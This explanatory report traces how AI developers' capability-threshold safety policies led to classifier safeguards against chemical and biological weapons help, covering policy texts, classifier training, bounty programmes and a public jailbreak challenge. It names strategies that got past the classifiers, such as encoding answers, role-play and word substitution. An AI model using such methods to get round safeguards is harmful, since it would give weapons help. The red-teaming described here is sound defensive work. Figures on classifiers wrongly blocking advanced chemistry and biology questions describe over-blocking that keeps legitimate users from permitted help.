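# How Capability-Threshold Safety Frameworks Led AI Developers to Deploy Classifiers

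## Background: what the commitments required, 2023 to April 2025

Capability-threshold safety frameworks are published policies in which an AI developer names dangerous abilities a future model might have and promises to add stronger protections before releasing a model with those abilities. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, issued its policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three companies included help with biological weapons among the abilities they would watch for.

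In 2025, two companies had to act on their commitments. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, released in May, had reached the company's weapons threshold, and OpenAI took a similar view of ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies added classifiers, separate models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges. Neither company's policy required classifiers by then, but both required evidence that the company's safeguards worked, whatever those safeguards were. That requirement developed gradually between September 2023 and April 2025.

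### Basic terms

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to act if a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) later described its own policy as one under which the company should introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model exceeded certain capability levels. In biology, developers define the threshold by a person and a task, such as whether someone with an undergraduate science degree could use the model to make and release a weapon.

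The answer depends on uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with what that person could do without it. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift, even if the text is alarming. The companies measured uplift against a fixed baseline in the past. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) uses the online resources available in 2023. If the baseline moved with the industry, each new model would be compared with the last and could seem to add little risk. To avoid such a "race to the bottom", Anthropic (2023) excluded other companies' language models from the comparison in the first version of its policy.

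Developers ordinarily protect against misuse through refusal training, which teaches the main model to decline harmful requests. Users get around it with jailbreaks, prompts that elicit help the model would otherwise withhold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is chiefly concerned with the universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Biosecurity specialists had advised the company that making biological weapons takes long, skilled and failure-prone work, so an attacker would need help over many conversations. A jailbreak that unlocks nearly every answer could provide that help throughout the project, while one that unlocks a single answer would be of little use.

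Refusals also make capability harder to measure. A model that declines every question about pathogens gets the same test score whether it knows a great deal or nothing. Developers therefore measure capability on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Anthropic also looked past refusals because a thief who stole the model could almost certainly retrain them away for less than 1% of the original training cost. The threshold thus concerns what the model knows and can do. The company considers safeguards afterwards, when it decides whether it may deploy the model.

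A classifier safeguard judges inputs or outputs independently of the main model's own judgement, and can block them. It is either a separate model or a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity. Suppose users send 100,000 messages, of which 100 seek help with a weapon, and the classifier flags 90 of those along with 500 harmless messages from students, doctors and curious people. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 90 out of 590, or about 15%. The 500 harmless messages it flags are false positives, about 0.5% of the harmless traffic.

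Real misuse is rare, so even a detector that seldom errs will mostly flag innocent people. A developer can set it to flag more readily, which catches more of the 100 but produces more false positives, or accept more misses to annoy fewer customers. The 90% in the example describes a fixed sample of messages, but an attacker who can try repeatedly will search for wording that falls in the other 10%. Developers therefore add red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to defeat the safeguard.

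### Who proposed if-then commitments, and why

Anthropic credited the idea to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and ARC Evals, an evaluation group later renamed METR. They were developing a template for "responsible scaling policies" when Anthropic wrote its own. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice on the text.

Anthropic later said it had struggled with how to address risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but might emerge quickly afterwards. Safeguards strict enough for a dangerous model would burden a harmless one for no benefit, while safeguards suited to the chatbots of 2023 might be useless two years later. By tying safeguards to a model's measured abilities, a company could delay stricter ones until it had a reason to adopt them. Anthropic stressed in 2023 that more capable models would also bring greater benefits, and that it aimed to make their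 use safe rather than prohibit them.

The company also hoped that the policy would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launch and build them sooner. Rivals might adopt similar policies, which could become industry standards or inform legislation. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have evidence to show other developers and governments. It expected governments to be helping with the most demanding safeguards, which no single company could manage alone, by the time they were needed.

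One clause put pressure on Anthropic's own staff by committing the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. A missing safeguard would hold up a product. The commitment's weakness was that Anthropic wrote the rule, measured the model and judged compliance. It could also amend the text with approval from its board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. Anthropic conceded at the start that it was "building the airplane while flying it", since nobody had yet built the systems that the higher levels described. It later found it hard to tell whether models had reached the thresholds, and in 2026 it rewrote the policy.

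### Anthropic's first policy, September 2023

Anthropic modelled its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, pairs a degree of danger with a set of precautions. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but that knowledge was too unreliable or too easily found elsewhere to raise the risk of catastrophe much. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm directly caused by a model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

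At ASL-2, Anthropic committed to publishing model cards (documents describing what a model can do and how the company tested it), enforcing an acceptable use policy, giving users a way to report problems, training its models to refuse harmful requests, and running automated detection. Claude.ai, Anthropic's API and its distribution partners already used a classifier to identify harmful prompts and answers, so classifiers were part of Anthropic's ordinary moderation well before any model approached ASL-3.

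The ASL-3 deployment measures set a much harder test. World-class experts, working with prompt engineers, would attack the deployed system, and Anthropic had to show that they could not extract information at a level of detail, accuracy and frequency that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected this red-teaming to take "at least many dozens of hours" for each topic area. It contrasted the requirement with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming."

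The original policy also listed specific measures in addition to that test. Anthropic would keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, monitor internal use, restrict the riskiest capabilities to vetted users, and patch newly found vulnerabilities promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. The policy also said that "classifiers or similar technologies should be deployed", in addition to refusal training, to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse. This applied to the level that Anthropic activated in 2025. A revision thirteen months after the policy's publication removed the wording and changed the character of the whole standard.

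### OpenAI and Google DeepMind join, December 2023 to May 2024

In its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In the CBRN category, a model scored medium if it gave experts meaningfully better help. It scored high if it let an expert develop a new kind of threat, or let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a CBRN threat.

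OpenAI scored each model before and after mitigations, and planned to get the second score by rerunning the same evaluations with the safeguards in place. It could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and continue developing one only if that score was high or below. A model that scored high before mitigations could therefore be released if the mitigations brought its score down to medium or below.

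That was a weak way to test a safeguard, and OpenAI itself later called it "flawed". If refusal training makes a model decline every question on a biology test, the model scores as though it knew no biology. But nobody in such a test tries to persuade the model to answer, so a low score after mitigation doesn't show whether the safeguards would hold under attack.

Google DeepMind announced its framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). The company planned to discuss it at an AI safety summit in Seoul the following week, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. The *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels as its triggers. These are levels of ability at which a model may pose severe risks, and the company set them for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity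 and machine-learning research. Biosecurity was the only one of the CBRN threats it included, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI addressed those threats as a group.

For a model that reached one of these levels, Google DeepMind set out "a spectrum of mitigation options" covering security and deployment. This left more room for choice than OpenAI's bar on releasing any model rated above medium. A second version of Google DeepMind's framework followed in February 2025. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, summarizes it as combining evaluations of how close a model was to a critical level with mitigations and deployment procedures for misuse risks.

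### Anthropic's revision of October 2024

Anthropic replaced its policy on 15 October 2024. In the change log, it described the new ASL-3 requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused." It removed the list of particular safeguards, including the sentence about classifiers, and instead stated the standard that safeguards had to meet.

The weapons threshold became more specific. A model would reach it if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to obtain or make CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic pictured attackers with funding and up to a year to work, but initially no specialised expertise. It admitted that the comparison with 2023 resources would be hard in practice.

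To stay at ASL-2, Anthropic also had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, using tests on versions without safety training and allowing for the tools a realistic attacker would have. If it could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still could not rule out the risk, and said it might apply the stronger safeguards during that period. The policy thus allowed precautionary activation, the application of safeguards without a finding that a model has crossed the threshold, seven months before Anthropic first used it.

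The ASL-2 deployment standard changed little. It still consisted of usage policies and model cards, refusal training with automated detection, protections for customers' fine-tuning, and channels for reporting vulnerabilities, which now included a bounty for universal jailbreaks. An auditor could check nearly all of these requirements by confirming that each measure was in place. None of them depended on how often the model's refusals held against someone determined to break them.

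At ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that its measures made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". It divided this requirement into seven criteria. The same wording remained in version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic quoted in full in May 2025.

The first criterion is threat modelling. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped how an adversary could catastrophically misuse the system, and to revise the map as needed. The other criteria depend on this one, because a safeguard that holds against the wrong attack is of little use. The second is defence in depth, a series of layers that each catch attempts the previous one missed. Anthropic's only example was a high overall recall rate "using harm refusal techniques". In 2023 it had used that phrase for training models to refuse, so a company reading only this criterion would have had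 no particular reason to use a classifier.

The red-teaming criterion is the closest the standard comes to a pass mark. Testers had to demonstrate that threat actors with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe, compared with other available tools. A system could therefore pass even if it leaked a single answer, or reliably leaked facts available in any library. Anthropic declined to fix the number of hours, the testers' level of access or the criteria for passing, arguing that a principled threshold would depend on how well it could monitor use and how fast it could respond to jailbreaks. The argument is reasonable, since a hole that the company closes within a day is less dangerous than one that stays open for months. But the 2023 text's figure of many dozens of expert hours,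 which an outsider could have checked, was no longer binding.

For rapid remediation, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix any breach quickly enough to keep the system from meaningfully increasing an adversary's ability to do harm. It suggested quick patching, referral to the police where appropriate, and keeping logs. For monitoring, the company had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and then review performance at reasonable intervals. Specifying the evidence first makes a bad result harder to explain away later. Anthropic suggested results from jailbreak bounties as one source of this evidence.

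The two remaining criteria cover trusted users and third-party platforms. Scientists who work on vaccines or pathogens may need answers that the safeguards are meant to block, so Anthropic had to set rules for giving trusted users a version with reduced safeguards. It also had to show that other controls, such as vetting, secure access and logging, gave equivalent assurance. Because customers also use Claude through other companies' platforms, where the surrounding safeguards might differ, Anthropic had to document how the model would meet all the criteria there.

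A parallel ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to protect the model's weights (its numerical parameters) against theft. The deployment criteria depended on that protection. Anthropic noted that red-teaming tests might be difficult or impossible to pass if it released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation, because fine-tuning would probably make the safeguards easy to bypass or remove.

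Anthropic would assemble the evidence in a safeguards report, which had to make an affirmative case that the measures met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, would decide whether it succeeded. Before going ahead, they would share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case failed, the company would restrict deployment. It could use interim measures that provided the same level of assurance, such as blocking responses, switching to a less capable model in one domain, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. Anthropic also promised to seek input from outside experts and to commission an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not the substance of the results.

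### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

Six months later OpenAI made a similar change. It dropped its scores before and after mitigation, which had combined how capable the underlying model was with how well its safeguards worked, and began assessing the two separately. It acknowledged that its new capabilities reports and safeguards reports paralleled Anthropic's.

OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, leaving High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model has High capability if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model has Critical capability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to complete the full engineering of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. The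 beta had also rated a model high if it enabled an expert to develop any new threat, but OpenAI dropped that clause. The remaining High threshold was close to Anthropic's, since both concerned helping people with ordinary technical training make weapons that experts already know how to make.

OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it released a High-capability model outside the company. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also required security controls at a matching standard. A safeguards report had to identify how the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and match each pathway to the safeguards meant to prevent it. The report also had to detail how effective those safeguards were, assess the remaining risk, and state any notable limitations in the evidence.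 OpenAI would choose how to measure each safeguard and set an efficacy threshold for it, but it published no figures for what would be sufficient.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and may act without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, the executive responsible for launching the product also decided whether the evidence allowed the launch. OpenAI said it would have third parties stress-test the safeguards where it judged this warranted and where high-quality testing was available.

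OpenAI could reduce its own safeguard requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that the reduction did not meaningfully increase overall risk, that OpenAI announced it, and that OpenAI stayed more protective than the other developer. Anthropic reserved a similar right, with a duty to press the US government for regulation.

OpenAI described what a successful case might look like in more detail than Anthropic did. In an appendix, it listed three claims a company could make about malicious users, with safeguards that might support each claim and evidence that might test it.

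| Claim | Examples of safeguards | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model | Refusal training; removal of dangerous knowledge; training against jailbreaks | Red-teamers' success for the resources they spend; jailbreaks found in earlier deployments; bounties and benchmarks |
| Usage monitoring: monitors stop or catch misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Auxiliary models that detect harmful tasks and jailbreak attempts; automatic blocking; human review; bans | Precision and recall under red-teaming; speed of human enforcement; time taken to patch a known jailbreak |
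| Trust-based access: the people who gain access will not misuse it | Identity checks; gradual release; limits that vary by user | Careful monitoring for abuse as access widens |

Classifiers appear in the middle row, as auxiliary models with the ability to block. OpenAI warned that the examples were illustrative, not a definitive checklist, and required only that one or more of the claims address every plausible known route to severe harm. A case based entirely on a well-trained main model would have met this requirement if OpenAI could show that the training held up under attack.

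## 2024 to February 2025: building classifiers to meet the standard

Anthropic's October 2024 policy required the company to show that its ASL-3 safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Late that year, it was unclear whether anyone could build such safeguards. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) examined what looked like an easier problem, in which a model only had to withhold detailed help with making a bomb. Commercial models with ordinary refusal training, models with extra training on thousands of known attacks, and several existing classifiers each failed against at least one kind of attack. The extra training helped most against attacks that resembled the training examples.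 A new classifier that read both the user's request and the model's answer did better overall, but one of 321 existing jailbreaks beat it consistently.

Anthropic staff co-wrote both papers, and the company's safeguards team met a similar difficulty. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the team trained a main model to refuse attacks that had succeeded, the improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from text to computer code. The team turned to separate classifiers, which it could retrain without changing how it trained Claude.

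Sharma and colleagues say they did the work "as part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commitments" and expected the classifiers to play a crucial role in deploying systems that required ASL-3. In its web announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic said it hoped to use the method for models past the policy's CBRN threshold.

### Why Anthropic aimed at universal jailbreaks

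The classifiers were meant to stop a model from making a novice as capable as an expert. Sharma and colleagues argued that a model could do this only if it answered nearly every question that came up over a long project. Its answers would also have to be reliable, because a novice cannot tell a correct protocol from a plausible wrong one. And they would have to be detailed and specific, because textbooks already cover general knowledge.

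A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions and in effect removes the model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain, so a classifier could let an occasional answer through and still succeed.

To be practical in a commercial product, the classifiers also could not add much to the cost of running the model or block many legitimate users. Chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waited for the complete text would leave users looking at a blank screen. Anthropic also wanted to be able to update what the classifiers blocked as its understanding of the threats changed.

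### From written rules to training data

Anthropic begins with what it calls a constitution, a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content the classifiers should block and the kinds they should allow. It had already used written principles in a similar way to train Claude. The published example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and with evading the controls on buying them. The allowed list is much longer and includes school chemistry, common medicines, cooking, water purification and subjects unrelated to chemistry. It even includes crimes such as phishing and counterfeiting, because this classifier was meant to block only chemical weapons content.

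Sharma and colleagues found that including examples from the allowed list in a classifier's training data improved robustness by more than 40%. These harmless examples help the classifier distinguish, for instance, a chemistry lesson from a weapons recipe. If it confuses the two, the developer has to set it leniently to limit false positives, and it then misses real attacks.

A helpful-only model turns the rules into training data by writing questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals, since a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would train the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. Anthropic then multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions that precede them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Seeing the same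 content in many forms forces the classifier to learn what the text means instead of how it is worded.

Anthropic added attacks from automated red-teaming to the prototype's training data. A helpful-only model received descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks, including long conversations that it outlined and then filled in. Many of these attacks got past the target model's refusals without obtaining an answer to the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Anthropic therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with what a model without safeguards would have given. It balanced them with a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training data. Anthropic left both out of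 the later version, which used less compute, because some of the supposedly harmless questions came too close to the forbidden categories.

### How the two classifiers work

The input classifier is a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned to read everything sent to the main model. A template wraps the conversation in a description of the task and ends partway through a sentence stating whether the conversation was harmful. The classifier gives its verdict by predicting the next word. Besides forbidden questions, it blocks attempts to set up a code with the main model or to disguise the answer in some other way. The output classifier reads only the answer, so it could miss a harmful answer that makes sense only alongside the request.

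The main model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer. The classifier can reuse its calculations for earlier tokens, so it does not have to reprocess the whole text each time.

Anthropic trained it to minimise the following quantity:

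$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here *t* stands for the tokens of an answer *T* tokens long. The label *y* is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and *p* is the classifier's estimate, after the first *T′* tokens, of the probability that the full answer will be harmful.

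The sum on the right adds up the binary cross-entropy (BCE), a penalty for a wrong estimate, at every token. For a harmful answer the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.11 for an estimate of 0.9, about 0.69 for an estimate of 0.5, and very large for an estimate near zero. For a harmless answer it is −log(1 − *p*), which penalises false alarms in the same way. Because every token counts towards the total, the classifier does better if it recognises a harmful answer early. It can't simply guess high from the start, since harmless answers often open with the same words. The best estimate after an ambiguous opening is the proportion of answers with that opening that turn out to be harmful.

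The term on the left is next-token prediction (NTP), the ordinary objective for training a language model, and λ sets its weight. This term regularises training by making the model less likely to fit the classification examples too closely and lose what it has already learned about language.

Stopping an answer is irreversible, so the decision to stop depends on the highest estimate the classifier has reached so far, even if later text looks innocent. Training on that running maximum from the start was unstable, because only the highest-scoring token provided a signal to learn from. Sharma and colleagues instead began with each token's own estimate and moved gradually to the running maximum, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training. The input classifier's sentence-completion format was more accurate in their comparisons, but they chose to score each token because this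 was simpler to run while an answer was streaming.

### The prototype against human attackers

Anthropic first tested a strict prototype, in which classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded that same model against questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic received 800 applications through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and invited 405 people, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 participants as active, meaning each sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

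The participants had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic explained how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered. For most of the programme, participants could also submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more, but a real attacker with no scientific training would not get this feedback.

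The headline figure of over 3,000 hours is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each participant was active. They chose the block length by comparing the logs with the hours that 69 participants reported. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warned that people may overstate their own hours, which would inflate the total.

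To grade the answers, Anthropic first put each question to a helpful-only model several times and made a rubric of the details that kept recurring, such as a piece of equipment or a duration. A language model then counted how many of these details appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if its score was at least half the average for unguarded answers.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at that level. When the graders required about as much detail as an unguarded model gave, no single report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but this was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer.

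The result was less clear at half detail, where nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions. Whether any of these came close to a universal jailbreak depends on what counts as "the vast majority" of queries. Sharma and colleagues thought most of the high scores came from weaknesses in the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, then received general technical information that happened to contain the right keywords. Others produced very long answers that scored points because of their length. But the bounty gave participants little reason to improve an answer once it had reached half detail, so their best scores may understate what they could have extracted. The questions also differed greatly in difficulty. Four reports had a half-detail answer to the hardest question and more than 30 had one to the easiest, so a different set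 of ten questions might have produced a different result.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against several versions of the system. A helpful-only model gave a passing answer to about 16% of them. This was probably low because participants had reworded their questions so heavily that even an unguarded model often misunderstood them. Refusal training reduced the share only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Part of the drop from 14% to 0.5% was to be expected, since the prompts came from people who had mostly failed against these classifiers.

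To translate the scores into a reduction in danger, Sharma and colleagues imagined a project of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assumed that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful participant, they assumed that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The average chance of completing a step then falls from 95% to 77%. Over 50 steps, they estimated, this reduces the chance of finishing the project by about five orders of magnitude. They offered the model only as an illustration. It treats every step as independent and equally difficult, and it allows no second attempts, although a real novice could notice a failure and ask again.

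The prototype showed that classifiers could resist people determined to get past them, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product.

### A version cheap enough to deploy

For the second system, Anthropic fine-tuned its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and limited them to chemical weapons. It expanded the list of allowed content, used more training data and more kinds of rewriting, and reset the thresholds. These classifiers protected the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

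Sharma and colleagues tested this system with automated attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons. The attacks combined published jailbreak techniques, attacks that Anthropic's own testers had found, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. The researchers discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model, and held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The guarded system refused over 95% of these, compared with 14% for Claude with refusal training alone. The grading was stricter on the system than it had been for the prototype, because an attack could succeed with an answer that covered only about a quarter as many of the rubric's topics as the unguarded model usually did. The answer still had to cover at least two topics, and a final check had to confirm that it answered the question.

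An output classifier can also fail by stopping an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues cut off each blocked answer at the token where the system would have intervened, then checked the text the user would already have seen. That text was harmful on its own in 1.17% of the attack attempts.

In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation required by an estimated 23.7%. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider CBRN rules, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%, so part of the reduction in false positives came from covering a narrower subject.

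Refusal rates also varied widely around the average. On real users' questions about chemistry, the main model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of a set of school and undergraduate chemistry questions, but 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions from the GPQA benchmark. Working chemists were therefore the people most likely to be blocked. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness, which suggests that the small ones were not capable enough to distinguish advanced chemistry from weapons chemistry. But a larger classifier would give up some of the savings that had made the system deployable.

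The results from the two systems were promising but incomplete. The prototype had withstood human attackers but was unusable. The version that needed less compute was usable, but its published results came from attacks assembled by a program, which does not study a defence and change its approach as a person does.

### The public challenge of February 2025

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers meant to block content about chemical weapons. Participants had a week to get the model to answer eight questions in order, and they could see whether an automatic grader had passed each answer. Two days later, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

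Nobody finished in the first five days, but four participants finished on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's jailbreak borderline, because that participant had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question and rework the approach for some others. The remaining two got the model to answer every question, but neither did so with a single method that met the contest's definition. The successful strategies included encoding the answers, role-play and substituting harmless words for dangerous ones. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

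Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) gives the result as four successes among 339 red-teamers. A footnote in the February announcement explains that the 339 were only those who had passed at least one question. Anthropic used this smaller group to see how the system performed against people with some skill at jailbreaking. In all, 13,960 people tried the demo, held more than 800,000 chats and spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more on it.

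The overall success rate of about 1.2% (four of 339 participants) is a poor guide to a determined attacker's chances, because most participants spent less time than those who succeeded. The four successful participants each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and 50 on average. All 339 together spent about 3,700 hours, or roughly 11 each, so at most 112 of them could have spent 33 hours. The success rate among those who did was therefore at least 3.6% and may have been much higher. Anthropic's policy envisaged attackers who could spend up to a year on a weapon. For an attacker with that much time and the necessary skill, 50 hours is not long.

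According to the same report, the successful participants progressed slowly. After answering seven questions, they still needed at least three more hours for the last one, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A method that worked on one question therefore had to be adjusted for the next. Outside the challenge, the attackers would have had no grader and could have checked an answer only by trying it in a laboratory, which is slow, expensive and dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

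Anthropic also argued that the jailbreaks made the answers worse. On its rubrics, passing answers to the first question averaged 4.2 points, compared with 6.8 for a helpful-only model, and those to the sixth averaged 6.0, compared with 9.6. Anthropic described the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher, but that was true of only seven questions. On the second, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, at 4.8 to 4.4. Anthropic acknowledged that participants generally moved on as soon as they passed a question, which probably explains much of the gap on the others.

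The challenge was also an imperfect test of how classifiers would perform in deployment. Anthropic later said that its production classifiers were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to produce fewer false positives, either of which could make them easier to bypass. It also expected attackers to improve with practice, since few had yet faced a model protected by classifiers.

### Repairing the classifiers after a jailbreak

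If a member of the public could find a universal jailbreak within a week, the safety of a deployed model would depend partly on how quickly Anthropic could detect and block the jailbreak. Anthropic's policy already required it to fix such vulnerabilities promptly, and Peng and colleagues had developed a method for doing so, called rapid response, in November 2024.

After a developer discovers one successful jailbreak, a language model summarises its strategy and writes many new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation. The developer retrains its input classifier on the new prompts, mixed with harmless ones, so that the classifier learns to recognise the strategy instead of memorising a single prompt. The method assumes that the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer afterwards, even if not quickly enough to block it.

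Peng and colleagues tested five ways of responding to six jailbreak strategies, using three main models. Retraining the input classifier worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of unseen variants, such as the same trick with an added layer of encoding, by a factor of more than 15. Retraining on the original examples alone left the average attack success rate at about 12%, and adding 1,000 generated prompts per strategy lowered it to about 1.3%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

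Anthropic then tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from the prototype's red-teaming programme. It split them by date, generated variants of the earlier half, and retrained a classifier on the result. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one or two hours to evaluate, although putting it into production could take days.

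This time, the errors affected biologists. The classifier wrongly flagged 21.5% of GPQA's biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought that more training examples of advanced but harmless biology would probably correct this. Without that correction, a company that retrained its classifier after every new jailbreak could gradually block harmless questions across a whole field.

Splitting the prompts by date made the test more realistic than a random split, because the classifier was evaluated on attacks written after those it was trained on. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier. They could not look for ways around the retrained one, as attackers would after a real patch. The 0.53% figure is therefore good evidence that retraining fixes a known weakness, but weaker evidence about how long it would take someone to find the next one.

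Peng and colleagues also noted that rapid response suits dangers that build up over a long series of exchanges, because the developer can intervene before the attacker has everything they need. If a single answer were enough to cause serious harm, retraining would come too late.

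## May 2025: Anthropic activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

By early 2025, Anthropic had classifiers it could afford to run and a way to repair them, but its policy did not yet require them for any model it had released. Claude Sonnet 3.7, its most recent model that spring, stayed at ASL-2 but had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. It decided to apply the ASL-3 standard to its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became mandatory, and it expected to improve them by operating them.

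In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 alongside the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 and activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models says the company had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold but could not "clearly rule out" the risk. Under the October 2024 policy, that doubt was enough to require the stronger safeguards. Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic said in its announcement that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

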